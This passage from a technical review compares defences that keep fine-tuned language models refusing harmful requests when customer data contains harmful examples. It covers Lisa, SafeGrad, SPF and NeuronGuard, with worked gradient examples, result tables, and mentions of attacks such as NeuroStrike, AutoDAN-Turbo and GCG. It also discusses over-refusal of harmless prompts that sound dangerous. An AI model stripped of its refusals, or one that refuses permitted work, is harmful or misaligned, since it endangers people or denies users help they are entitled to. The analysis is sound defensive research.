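| 0 | 49.0% | 95.4% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 95.9% |
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 40.9% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 36.3% | 94.5% |

These runs are better evidence about drift than the comparison of splits, because the data and the number of steps stay the same. Stronger penalties reduced both the drift and the refusal loss. The summed gradient also approached zero, whereas under plain alternation it fell at first and then rose. At ρ = 10, the harmful score was only 2.4 points above its value before fine-tuning, and accuracy dropped by less than one point.

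The last column of the previous table complicates the explanation, because the penalty without refusal data gave a lower harmful score than Lisa at every ratio. Without refusal blocks there are no new switching points, and Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty then holds the weights near the original aligned model. In the one-weight example, a fixed anchor at x = 0 with ρ = 2 likewise stops the user training at 1/3, while Lisa ends at 0.6. Much of the penalty's benefit could therefore come from making the model learn less from the user data, including the harmful examples, which would happen whether or not the gradients conflict.

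Film reviews are an easy enough task that slower learning makes little difference. On maths problems, Lisa lowered the harmful score of Llama2-7B from 48.0% under plain alternation to 36.8%, but accuracy fell from 23.0% to 17.9%. The accuracy of OPT-2.7B, a smaller model, fell from 7.4% to 2.4%. With Mistral-7B, however, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 28.0% and the harmful score fell from 43.4% to 36.7%.

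### Later tests of Lisa and of the drift explanation

Other groups have confirmed that Lisa reduces harm, with a similar loss of maths accuracy. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, Ham and colleagues found that it lowered the harmful score of Gemma2-9B from 26.1% to 7.6% and that of Qwen2-7B from 11.3% to 2.7%. Simply mixing refusals into the data gave harmful scores of 9.1% and 6.9%, but the resulting models solved 4 and 8 percentage points more of the maths problems than those trained with Lisa. As described earlier, Lisa also protects less well when the harmful ratio is high.

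Alternating may be counterproductive on harmless data. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, reports attack success rates of up to 39% for Lisa after harmless fine-tuning, against 12% to 25% for ordinary LoRA training and for Vaccine, a defence that changes the alignment stage. At a harmful ratio of 0.3 the order reversed, with 18.6% for Lisa and 38.5% for both of the others. Perhaps the added refusal data was lower in quality than the safety training the model already had. If so, adding it would help only once the user data had done serious damage.

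Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested the assumption that a model stays safe if its weights stay close to those of the aligned model. They trained on harmful examples while strictly limiting that distance. Between step 60 and step 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Learning an ordinary task moved the weights by more than 2. Training had produced a harmful model by changing the weights while keeping them at almost the same distance from the start.

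This is strong evidence that staying close to the aligned model is not enough to keep a model safe, but weaker evidence against Lisa itself. Lu and colleagues describe Lisa as limiting the distance from the aligned model, but its anchor moves at every switch, and its refusal blocks push against harmful directions that a distance penalty cannot detect. In their comparison on Llama3.1-8B, at a harmful ratio of 0.1, Lisa's harmful score averaged 52.5% over four tasks, compared with 70.7% for undefended training. Those runs lasted only about 630 steps. Lu and colleagues say they used the recommended settings. If these included blocks of 100 steps on refusals and 900 on user data, training ended during the first user block and the model never went back to the refusals.

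The choice of ρ affects such comparisons too. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) tried ρ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for its Lisa baseline and chose 0.1 as the best balance between safety and task performance. In the original Lisa experiments on film reviews, a ρ of 0.1 lowered the harmful score by only 1.6 points.

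## Experiments that remove the opposing part of one gradient

Lisa limits how far the weights move but doesn't change the direction of each gradient. SafeGrad, which Yi and colleagues designed after measuring the cosines described earlier, changes the direction of the user gradient. At each step where the user gradient opposes the safety gradient, it subtracts the opposing part. If gradient conflict is the main reason models lose their refusals, this should preserve most of them.

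### How SafeGrad computes a step

A step of SafeGrad works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of user data and compute the user gradient g_u.
2. Draw a batch of refusal data and compute the safety gradient g_s.
3. If g_u · g_s is negative, replace g_u with g_u′ = g_u − (g_u · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s. Otherwise, let g_u′ = g_u.
4. Move the weights against g_u′ + w · g_s.

The replacement in step 3 is a projection that makes the user gradient perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a small step along the projected gradient has almost no effect on the safety loss.

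In the earlier two-weight example, g_s = (1, 0), g_u = (−2, 3) and w = 1. The inner product is −2 and ‖g_s‖² is 1, so g_u′ = (−2, 3) + 2 · (1, 0) = (0, 3), and the combined direction is (1, 3). The safety loss falls by η, whereas adding the original gradients would raise it by η. The user loss falls by 7η instead of 11η, so the model learns the customer's task more slowly.

Plain addition with a safety weight of 3 gave exactly the same step. There is always such a weight, because under conflict SafeGrad's combined direction equals

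g_u + (w + |cos| · ‖g_u‖ / ‖g_s‖) · g_s

SafeGrad is therefore a weighted sum whose safety weight rises when the conflict is stronger or the user gradient is longer relative to the safety gradient. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) proved in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that the gradient surgery of Yu and colleagues similarly amounts to rescaling each task's loss by a factor that changes at every step.

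To first order, a projected step changes the two losses by

change in L_s ≈ −η w ‖g_s‖²

change in L_u ≈ −η ((1 − cos²) ‖g_u‖² − w |g_u · g_s|)

The safety loss cannot rise, however long the user gradient is, but the user loss still can. In the example, the user loss changes by −η(9 − 2w), so it rises if w exceeds 4.5. With a cosine of −0.05 and gradients of equal length, the limit on w is about 20, and it grows in proportion to the length of the user gradient relative to the safety gradient.

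Over a long run, this rule can also end at a different point from training with a fixed weight w on the safety loss. In the one-weight example, with safety loss ½x² and user loss ½(x − 1)², the gradients are opposed between 0 and 1. Projection removes the whole user gradient there, and the remaining safety gradient moves x back towards 0, whatever the value of w. A weighted sum would settle at 1/(1 + w). SafeGrad thus gives refusals priority over the task, and the model learns from the user data only where this doesn't raise the safety loss. A real model has many more weights, so it can usually learn film reviews without changing its refusals. But it might learn very little from a security company's data if the company's legitimate task resembles the harmful prompts.

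SafeGrad tests for conflict once per step, using all the trainable weights together. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same one-sided projection to a penalty that keeps a model close to its original state, and the penalty's strength varies by layer as well as by step. This difference could matter for refusals because a single test over all the weights could miss conflict that is limited to some of them. Cai and colleagues found conflict in about half of a model's attention heads even though the average cosine was near zero.

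### Which gradient to project

Yu and colleagues remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then add the results. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao and colleagues change only one gradient, which they choose at random each time the two conflict. They choose at random to avoid favouring either objective, and change only one to avoid shrinking the step unnecessarily. The table applies each rule to the two-weight example with w = 1.

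| Rule | Combined direction | Change in safety loss | Change in user loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (−1, 3) | +η | −11η |
| Project the user gradient | (1, 3) | −η | −7η |
| Project the safety gradient | (−1.31, 3.46) | +1.31η | −13η |
| Project both | (0.69, 3.46) | −0.69η | −9η |

Projecting both gradients is the only method certain to lower both losses to first order. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which concerns neural networks that solve physics equations, proves this for any two conflicting gradients that are not exactly opposed. It also proves that the two losses fall in proportion to the squared lengths of their gradients. In the example, the user loss falls 13 times as much as the safety loss. If the user gradient were 20 times as long as the safety gradient, the user loss would fall 400 times as much. The method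 is therefore a poor choice for a provider whose model already refuses reliably, because that model's safety gradient is short.

Projecting the safety gradient is worse for refusals than adding the gradients without any projection. NeuronGuard projects the safety gradient in about half of the steps with conflict. Averaged over its random choice of which gradient to project, the safety loss in the example rises by 0.15η and the user loss falls by 10η. The sum of the two vectors it adds can still oppose the original safety gradient. Gao and colleagues write that their update always lets both objectives make progress in directions that do not oppose each other, but this is true only of the two vectors before they are added.

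### A safety loss that compares whole distributions

SafeGrad's second component is the KL safety loss introduced earlier. The ordinary refusal loss considers only the probability of the next token in a written refusal, whereas the KL loss compares the original model's whole output distribution, P₀, with the current model's, P:

D_KL(P₀ ‖ P) = Σ P₀(token) · log (P₀(token) / P(token))

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss averages this quantity over the refusal data.

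The two losses differ in the errors that produce the gradient. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a harmful prompt with "I" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 25% of the time, and the written refusal starts with "Sorry". The ordinary loss has an error of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 on "Sorry", so it trains the model to change the wording of a refusal it would have given anyway. Under the KL loss, the error on each token is the current probability minus the original one, which starts at zero for both openings. If training on user data later raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.01 to 0.30, the KL error on that token becomes 0.29.

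The KL gradient is zero at the first step, so SafeGrad applies the first user gradient in full, including any contribution from harmful examples. The KL gradient then grows as the weights drift, and projection removes the part of the user gradient that would move the model further from its original answers.

This combination has an advantage over a fixed weight early in training, when the safety gradient is short. The correction w · g_s is then tiny, but the part that projection removes has length |cos| · ‖g_u‖, which does not depend on that gradient's length. A drawback of the KL loss is that it preserves whatever the original model did, so if that model answered some harmful prompts in the refusal data, the loss trains the new model to keep answering them.

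### Results on three models and three tasks

Yi and colleagues tested a range of harmful ratios using Gemma-3-4B and film reviews. The average harmful score was 4.02% with SafeGrad, 22.84% with SafeInstr and 49.36% without a defence. SafeGrad's score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% across the ratios, while SafeInstr's rose steeply as the ratio increased. At the lowest ratio, the two methods were about equally safe.

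They repeated the experiment with news topics and maths problems on the same model, and with film reviews on two larger models. Each cell gives the harmful score followed by task accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the five ratios.

| Model and task | No defence | SafeInstr | PTST | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, film reviews | 49.4 / 94.3 | 22.8 / 94.2 | 11.7 / 93.4 | 4.0 / 93.7 |
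| Gemma-3-4B, news topics | 42.0 / 86.7 | 20.0 / 86.7 | 14.6 / 83.1 | 3.9 / 85.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, maths | 33.2 / 60.0 | 20.9 / 56.2 | 6.8 / 57.4 | 3.8 / 66.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 53.1 / 94.7 | 31.6 / 94.3 | 16.3 / 94.0 | 2.9 / 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 45.5 / 95.3 | 30.3 / 95.1 | 9.8 / 95.0 | 5.8 / 95.0 |

SafeGrad had the lowest harmful score in every row. Compared with undefended training, it lost less than one point of accuracy on the two classification tasks and gained 6.2 points on maths. A method that only removes parts of the user gradient should not normally make the model better at the user's task. The original model may already have been able to solve many of the maths problems, and the KL loss may have preserved this ability by limiting how much the model changed. Yi and colleagues don't report the original model's accuracy, which would help to check this.

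The protection uses a lot of GPU resources, which Yi and colleagues measured in gigabyte-hours (GPU memory in use multiplied by running time). These figures are for a run of 1,000 steps, and the harmful scores match those in their main results at a ratio of 0.2.

| Method | Cost (GB-hours) | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.32 | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Lisa | 18.31 | 43.3% | 93.9% |
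| SafeGrad with the ordinary refusal loss | 14.43 | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| SafeGrad with the KL loss | 27.71 | 4.4% | 93.5% |

SafeGrad with the ordinary loss takes about twice as much computation as undefended training because it computes a second gradient at every step. The KL loss nearly doubles the computation again because it also needs the original model's outputs. A provider using LoRA may not need to keep a second copy of the model in memory for this, since LoRA leaves the original weights intact and the provider could recover the original model by switching off the added matrices. The provider would still have to run the model an extra time at each step.

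### What lowered the harmful score

Besides using projection, SafeGrad differs from SafeInstr by using a different safety loss and training on refusals much more heavily. Refusals have an implicit weight of about 0.1 under SafeInstr and 1 under SafeGrad. If SafeGrad's refusal batches contain ten examples, like its user batches, the model processes 10,000 refusals over the run, compared with 1,000 under SafeInstr.

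Yi and colleagues do not report a run that uses the same safety loss and weight but adds the gradients without projecting them, so their results do not isolate the effect of projection. They do compare the two safety losses, using projection with both. At a harmful ratio of 0.2, the harmful score was 32.7% with SafeInstr, 11.7% with projection and the ordinary loss, and 4.4% with projection and the KL loss. The KL loss accounts for 7.3 points of the improvement over SafeInstr. The other 21 points come from projection and the extra refusal training together, in unknown proportions.

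The choice of loss matters far more with fewer refusals. At a ratio of 0.1 with ten refusals, the harmful score was 31.5% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the KL loss. The ordinary-loss score is almost twice the 16.7% that SafeInstr got with 100 refusals and no projection. So projection gives little protection if the safety gradient poorly reflects what the model needs to preserve.

Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of information in each loss, since the KL loss uses the whole distribution and the ordinary loss uses only one token at a time. Memorisation may also contribute, and could explain why refusals erode over many epochs. With batches of ten, the model would process each of the ten refusals 1,000 times. The KL loss uses the model's original answers as the target, so there is no new wording to memorise. Under this loss, increasing the number of refusals from 10 to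 200 changed the harmful score by only about a point.

The safety weight also had little effect. When Yi and colleagues raised w from 0.5 to 100, the harmful score fell from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. This fits the prediction that a projected run ends near the minimum of the safety loss at any positive weight. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the KL loss is strong enough on its own at a weight of 0.5. A run with projection and w = 0 would help distinguish the two explanations, because the safety gradient would then correct the user gradient without training the model directly.

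Joint training without projection might also do well. In runs by Ham and colleagues, it kept the harmful score at or below 4.3% up to a ratio of 0.3, even though the gradients often conflicted. But those runs started from a different model and used ten times as many safety examples as SafeGrad, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

### How much a small projection can do

Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 at a harmful ratio of 0.25. At that cosine, projection removes a component only 5% as long as the user gradient, and the projected gradient keeps 99.9% of the original length. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), which studies models that both interpret and generate images, argues that projection does almost nothing when gradients are this close to perpendicular, so training behaves like ordinary joint training.

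That argument is weaker for refusals, because the user gradient can be much longer than the safety gradient. If it is 20 times as long, the 5% that projection removes is as long as the whole safety gradient, and removing it is equivalent to raising the safety weight in the weighted sum from 1 to 2. If the user gradient is 200 times as long, the equivalent weight is 11. If the gradients are equally long, it is only 1.05, and projection makes almost no difference. The cosines that Yi and colleagues report don't show which case applies.

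The small component also contains all of the user gradient's first-order effect on the safety loss, so removing it at every step could prevent a large cumulative change. However, SafeGrad removes the component along the gradient of one batch of refusals, which differs from the gradient over all refusals. If the gradients of two refusal batches typically have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a projection removes on average about 40% of the true opposing component.

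Batch noise can also make SafeGrad protect refusals where there is no real conflict. Suppose the cosine between the user and safety batch gradients averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In ordinary training, the steps that harm refusals and those that help them roughly cancel out. SafeGrad removes the harmful component from the harmful steps and leaves the helpful ones unchanged, which raises the average cosine to about 0.02. The user data then helps to lower the safety loss, even though the full gradients are perpendicular. This would protect the model, but the protection comes from treating random errors unequally, and a larger safety weight could have the same effect.

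### NeuronGuard with and without projection

Gao and colleagues ran the comparison missing for SafeGrad by training NeuronGuard with and without projection on harmless film reviews, then attacking the finished models. Five of the attacks disguise harmful prompts, and the sixth, NeuroStrike, switches off the neurons most associated with refusing. The table gives attack success rates and task accuracy in per cent, with the five prompt attacks averaged.

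| Training | Prompt attacks | NeuroStrike | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.4 | 89 | 93 |
| Safety loss without projection | 12.2 | 80 | 59 |
| Both gradients projected | 12.2 | 22 | 66 |
| One gradient projected at random | 0.8 | 4 | 92 |

Random projection improved both safety and accuracy compared with adding the gradients, using the same losses and weights. This appears to be strong evidence for the method. Gao and colleagues average their results over ten random seeds, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference.

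But conflict alone doesn't explain the size of the effect. Film-review labelling has two possible answers, so 59% is only slightly better than guessing. Capable models of similar size can label most reviews correctly before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the run without projection destroyed an ability the model already had. Competition with an unrelated refusal task would not normally cause such a loss, and none occurred in the joint training runs described earlier.

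The average direction of the update cannot explain the result either. At any set of weights, the average step under random projection is exactly halfway between the step that adds the gradients and the step that projects both. Adding the gradients gave 59% accuracy and projecting both gave 66%, but random projection gave 92%. The benefit must therefore come from the randomness, from an interaction with the optimiser, or from a problem with the other two runs, such as a learning rate that suited only the full method.

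The run without projection might have succeeded with a lower safety weight. Gao and colleagues varied the weight only for the full method, where raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowered accuracy from 93% to 89% and NeuroStrike's success rate from 8% to 2%. The comparison therefore shows only that projection works better than plain addition at one weight, which may be a bad choice for plain addition.

The experiment is also weak evidence about whether projection protects existing refusals from a malicious customer, because the user data contained no harmful examples and NeuronGuard's unusual safety loss may have caused much of the gradient conflict.

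### The case for a tuned weighted sum

Multi-task learning researchers have argued about gradient surgery since Yu and colleagues introduced it. Critics claim that a weighted sum of the task losses works equally well when tuned as carefully. If they are right, SafeGrad's advantage might disappear against a joint loss with a better safety weight.

Kurin and colleagues compared several specialised methods, including gradient surgery, with plain addition of the losses. They used three sets of image tasks and the simulated robot tasks on which Yu and colleagues had reported a clear benefit from gradient surgery. After they added standard techniques against overfitting and, for the robot tasks, normalised the rewards differently, no method consistently beat plain addition. Gradient surgery also took more than a week on 50 robot tasks, compared with about 15 hours for plain addition. The extra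 time is much smaller with only two objectives.

Their explanation is that gradient surgery acts as regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. With two tasks, projecting both gradients stops training at any point where they are exactly opposed, even if the joint loss could fall further. In the one-weight example, training would stop at any weight between 0 and 1. Fitting the data less closely is useful to a provider when some of the data is harmful, but other methods achieve this with less computation. One is the fixed proximal penalty that Huang and colleagues tested without refusals, although it reduced accuracy on film reviews.

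In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared gradient surgery and other methods with weighted sums of the losses at many different weights, which is a stronger test than using a single weighting. They trained models to translate English into French and a second language, varied the share of French data from 10% to 90%, and plotted the losses on the two languages against each other. Gradient surgery and the other methods landed on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. The weights that gradient surgery implied also hardly changed during most runs, so it behaved like a fixed weighting.

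Xin and colleagues also warn that tuning can easily produce an apparent improvement. When they simulated a search over only three learning rates, the choice of those rates caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed. Yi and colleagues used one learning rate for every method. That alone probably can't explain a drop from 23% to 4%, since multi-task methods usually differ by far less, but a tenfold difference in safety weight might.

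The dispute continues in *AutoScale* (2025), which accepts that weighted sums often match or beat more complex methods, but points out that finding good weights usually takes several training runs and that a weighted sum can't reach some compromises if the trade-off curve is not convex. Xin and colleagues' proof that no method can beat a well-chosen weighted sum applies only to convex losses, and the losses of language models aren't convex.

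Newer results on language models are mixed. *GRAIN* (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA, with and without gradient surgery, using ten seeds each. On medical questions, surgery lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.6% to 66.4% but raised that of Mistral-7B from 46.1% to 69.9%. Without surgery, Mistral's accuracy had a standard deviation of 19 points between seeds, which surgery reduced to 1.1. On maths, the changes ranged from −0.1 to +3.5 points. The groups whose gradients conflicted were random selections from the same dataset and so had the same objective. Any benefit must therefore have come from handling noise or from regularisation, which supports the explanation by Kurin and colleagues.

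Translation researchers know their data and can choose weights to suit it, but a provider does not know the harmful ratio of a customer's file. A weight that is sufficient at a ratio of 0.05 may be too low at 0.25. SafeGrad's effective weight rises with the conflict, which could be an advantage even if, for each file, some fixed weight would have done equally well.

The provider could also choose a high weight for every customer. With SafeGrad, w = 100 lowered accuracy on film reviews by only about one point, and a plain sum with w = 100 would put no more weight on safety than SafeGrad did. The missing experiment is a sweep of w from 0.5 to 100 with the KL loss and no projection, repeated at each harmful ratio. If SafeGrad were safer than every plain sum of similar accuracy, the improvement would be due to projection. If it were only as safe as those sums, the benefit would come from the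 KL loss and the weight.

### What AdamW does to a projected gradient

The guarantee that projection leaves the safety loss unchanged applies to plain gradient steps. AdamW rescales the gradient after the projection, so the actual step may not be perpendicular to the safety gradient.

With the earlier gradients g_u = (3, 1) and g_s = (−1, 2), projecting the user gradient gives (2.8, 1.4), which is perpendicular to g_s. If AdamW then shrinks the second coordinate to a third, the user part of the step becomes about (2.8, 0.47), and its inner product with the safety gradient is −1.87. Without projection, the inner product would have been −2.33, so projection removed only a fifth of the opposition in the actual step. Shrinking the first coordinate instead would again make the inner product positive.

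AdamW also averages each gradient with those from recent steps. SafeGrad made each earlier user gradient perpendicular only to the safety gradient from its own step, which was computed on a different batch and at different weights. The average of these user gradients can therefore oppose the current safety gradient even before the rescaling.

Other papers on projection acknowledge this gap. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) proves its theorems for plain gradient steps and states that they do not cover AdamW, which it uses in its experiments. *MCPDisCo* (2026), on training agents that use software tools, states that projection does not guarantee steady improvement when steps have finite size or gradients are noisy.

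*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much AdamW's rescaling undoes a gradient projection. It trains models to stop refusing harmless prompts, and removes the part of that task's gradient that lies along a set of directions associated with proper refusals. The proposed measure, leakage, is the length of the rescaled gradient's component along those directions, divided by that gradient's total length. Leakage is zero if AdamW preserves the projection, and comparing it with the same ratio for an unprojected gradient shows how much of the projection's effect survives.

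At a harmful ratio of 0.25, Yi and colleagues plot a cosine of exactly zero after every projection. This confirms that the algorithm computes the projection correctly, but they measure the cosine before AdamW changes the gradient. The cosine between the safety gradient and the final weight update would show how much conflict remained in the steps that produced SafeGrad's low harmful scores.

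## Experiments that protect a whole subspace of safety directions

SafeGrad removes one direction from the user gradient and then adds the safety gradient, so its low harmful scores could come from the removal, the extra training on refusals, or both. Zhang and colleagues found that a few directions hold most of the safety gradient, and they built safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) on that finding. SPF removes multiple directions from the user gradient and doesn't add the safety gradient. Because SPF never trains the model to refuse, it is a cleaner test of whether gradient conflict causes the loss of refusals.

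### How SPF computes a step

A step of SPF works as follows:

1. Compute the user gradient from a batch of 64 user examples.
2. Compute the safety gradient from one refusal example, which stays the same throughout training. The prompt asks how to bypass safety checks, and the answer declines in two short sentences.
3. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, move the weights against the user gradient as usual.
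4. If it is negative, take each weight matrix separately. Decompose its safety gradient into singular patterns, keep the output directions U_k of the k strongest, and replace the user gradient G_u with G_u − U_k U_kᵀ G_u.
5. Move the weights against the result.

SPF removes much more of the user gradient than SafeGrad does. Suppose a 2×2 matrix has one row per output and one column per input. With rows separated by semicolons, let the safety gradient be [1, 0; 0, 0] and the user gradient be [−2, 3; 1, 4]. Their inner product is −2. SafeGrad would change only the −2 entry, leaving [0, 3; 1, 4]. SPF with k = 1 would delete the whole first row, leaving [0, 0; 1, 4].

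The 3 in that row has no first-order effect on the safety loss, because the refusal example doesn't activate the second input. But a different harmful prompt might activate that input and require the same output to trigger a refusal. This could be why one example about security checks protects refusals on other subjects. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, ten output directions make up 40,960 of about 16.8 million dimensions, while SafeGrad removes a single dimension from the whole model.

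The rule is also cruder than SafeGrad's because it tests for conflict only once, over all the weights. If it finds a conflict, it removes directions from every matrix, including those where the two gradients agree, and so discards updates that would have helped refusals. If the overall inner product is positive, it removes nothing, even from matrices where the gradients conflict.

The removal may also be incomplete. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest patterns contain 85% of the safety gradient's energy (squared length), so the remainder has about 39% of the gradient's length and can still conflict with the user data. The remainder is probably smaller for a single short refusal, which has few tokens and so produces few patterns.

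### What the two theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues prove one theorem about learning the task and another about keeping refusals. According to the first, removing k directions from matrices with r rows slows convergence on the user data by a factor of at most

r / (r − k)

With 4,096 rows the factor is 1.002 for k = 10 and 1.32 for k = 1,000. The second theorem limits how much the safety loss can rise over T steps:

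rise in L_s ≤ M_s η · (fall in L_u) + ½ M_s M_u η³ T σ²

M_s and M_u are the maximum curvatures of the safety loss and the user loss, and σ² is the variance of the user gradient between batches. A lower learning rate η shrinks both terms. The second term grows with the length of training, so the theorem does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing indefinitely.

Both proofs assume plain gradient descent with the removal applied at every step. The drift bound also assumes that the removal eliminates the whole safety gradient. Zhang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient. At their learning rate of 0.00002, one step over 8 billion weights could have a length of about 1.8, compared with 0.00002 for a plain step on a gradient of length 1. The bound depends on the squared length of the step, so it doesn't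 apply to their experiments.

The convergence theorem makes a stranger assumption, that the safety subspace is random and unrelated to the user gradient. This contradicts the paper's measurements, in which the two gradients conflict. The contradiction matters most for harmful data. Together, the theorems imply that a model could learn wholly harmful data at almost full speed while its refusals barely changed, but a model can't do both when the prompts are similar. Training with SPF stops wherever the remaining part of the user gradient is zero, which could be very close to the starting point if most of a harmful gradient lies in the safety subspace.

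Even harmless data seems to overlap with the subspace more than the theorem allows. At k = 100, the predicted slowdown is only 2.5%, but Zhang and colleagues found a noticeable drop in maths accuracy.

### Results, and what counts as utility on harmful data

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models for five epochs on each of three datasets. The table gives attack success rates, then the task score with no defence and with SPF, all in per cent.

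| Model and data | Before | No defence | SPF | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 84.9 / 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 / 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B, harmful | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 | – |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 51.5 / 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 85.6 / 85.1 |
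| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 80.9 / 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 12.1 | 27.0 | 1.5 | 99.3 / 99.2 |

The harmful data has no task score because learning the task is the harm. Zhang and colleagues instead measure utility with a general knowledge test, on which Llama scores 68.5% before training and 68.1% afterwards, with or without SPF. This result is little evidence about the method, since even undefended training on the harmful examples barely lowers the score, and a defence that blocked training entirely would do just as well.

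On all three models, SPF kept the attack success rate within half a point of its starting value, as we would expect if it blocked nearly all learning from the harmful examples. A provider would be happy with that outcome, but it is different from learning a task while staying safe. Measuring the loss on the harmful examples would show which of the two had happened.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better test on a mixed dataset, adding the 100 harmful examples to about 7,500 maths problems (a harmful ratio of 1.3%) and training Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs. Without a defence, the trained model had an attack success rate of 97.4% and solved 84.9% of the test problems. With SPF, the figures were 0.0% and 84.7%. The next best defence, DeepAlign, gave 1.5% and 83.6% using 256 refusals, and SafeInstr gave 29.4% and 82.7% using 1,000. SPF took 1.61 GPU-hours, 28% more than undefended training.

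They also varied k on the same mixture. The attack success rate was high at k = 0, where SPF reduces to ordinary training, and close to zero at k = 10. These runs used the same data and never trained on refusals, so the difference comes from removing part of the user gradient. This is stronger evidence for the conflict explanation than any SafeGrad result. The experiments lack a control that removes ten output directions taken from an unrelated dataset. If that also kept the model safe, the benefit would come from restricting the update in general.

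Zhang and colleagues' second safety measure, the average of GPT-4's grades from 1 to 5, adds no information independent of the attack success rate. In 19 of the 21 distinct entries in their main safety table, the average grade equals 1 + 4 × the attack success rate, to two decimal places. (One of the two exceptions is undefended Qwen on code, where that table has a rate of 21.8% but two others have 27.0%, which fits the formula.) If GPT-4's grades produced this match, it would have had to use only the lowest and highest grades and find exactly as many harmful answers as the HarmBench classifier.

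### Why refusals improve on Mistral

Mistral starts with an attack success rate of 23.6%. Ordinary training on maths raises it to 29.4%, and SPF lowers it to 1.8%, although no step trains the model to refuse. A method that only prevented damage should have left the rate near 23.6%.

Training on a refusal directly has a weaker effect. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models that had already been fine-tuned by training them for ten epochs on a single refusal. The study shares its first author with SPF, uses the same three models and reports the same rates before and after maths training. After maths training, the repair lowered the rate from 7.6% to 0.0% for Llama, from 14.5% to 9.1% for Qwen and from 29.4% to 16.4% for Mistral, while SPF's rates were 0.3% for Qwen and 1.8% for Mistral. After training on harmful data, however, the repaired Mistral model had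 the lower rate, at 16.4% compared with 24.0% for SPF.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sign test. SPF removes safety directions from steps that conflict with refusals and applies the other steps in full, including any part that makes refusals more likely. The user data therefore also trains the model to refuse. SafeGrad's projection has the same one-sided effect on batch noise, as described earlier.

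The table partly supports this. Harmful examples conflict with refusals at nearly every step, so few steps should be helpful, and the rates do stay at their starting values on harmful data. Maths and code examples occasionally agree with refusals, and the rates fall on those data.

The size of the fall in attack success is harder to explain. Suppose the cosine on maths data averages −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If SPF removed all the opposition from the conflicting steps and left the others unchanged, the average would rise to about 0.01. The push towards refusing would then be a little over half as strong as the ordinary push away from it. But SPF lowered Mistral's attack success rate by 21.8 percentage points, nearly four times the 5.8 points by which ordinary training raised it. Attack success need not change in proportion to the push, but the discrepancy is large.

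Results from longer training make the explanation less convincing. Zhang and colleagues report that the rate quickly approaches zero with more epochs on all three datasets, including the harmful one, which should contain almost no helpful steps.

The gains also extend to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. An automated attack called AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 96.9% of attempts against the original Mistral model and 33.6% after SPF training on database queries. For GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt, the figures were 69.8% and 10.4%. It would be surprising if learning to write database queries alone made the model this much more resistant to jailbreaks than the original.

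One possible reason is that the model has become too ready to refuse. Its scores on maths and general knowledge show that it doesn't refuse everything, but those tests contain few prompts that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like those on which Bianchi and colleagues found exaggerated refusals. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the 1.8% figure reflects better judgement or just more caution.

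A second missing experiment would check the sign-test explanation by having SPF remove the safety directions at every step, as its theorems assume. No step could then make refusals more likely through those directions, so Mistral's rate should return to about 23.6%. If it stayed near 2%, something else would have to explain the improvement.

### When refusals conflict with harmless prompts

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* studies the opposite conflict, over-refusal, in which training a model to refuse harmful prompts also teaches it to refuse harmless ones that sound similar. The training set has 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary instructions, and 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts with helpful answers.

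The paper's method, GOAL, computes a separate gradient for each of the harmful examples before training and finds the ten directions that carry most of the gradients' energy. During training it removes those directions, without a sign test, from the gradients of the dangerous-sounding prompts and leaves the refusal gradients intact. These are ten dimensions of the whole set of trainable weights, so GOAL removes far less than SPF does. The full method also has a second loss that pushes the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts apart, but the paper tests the removal without it.

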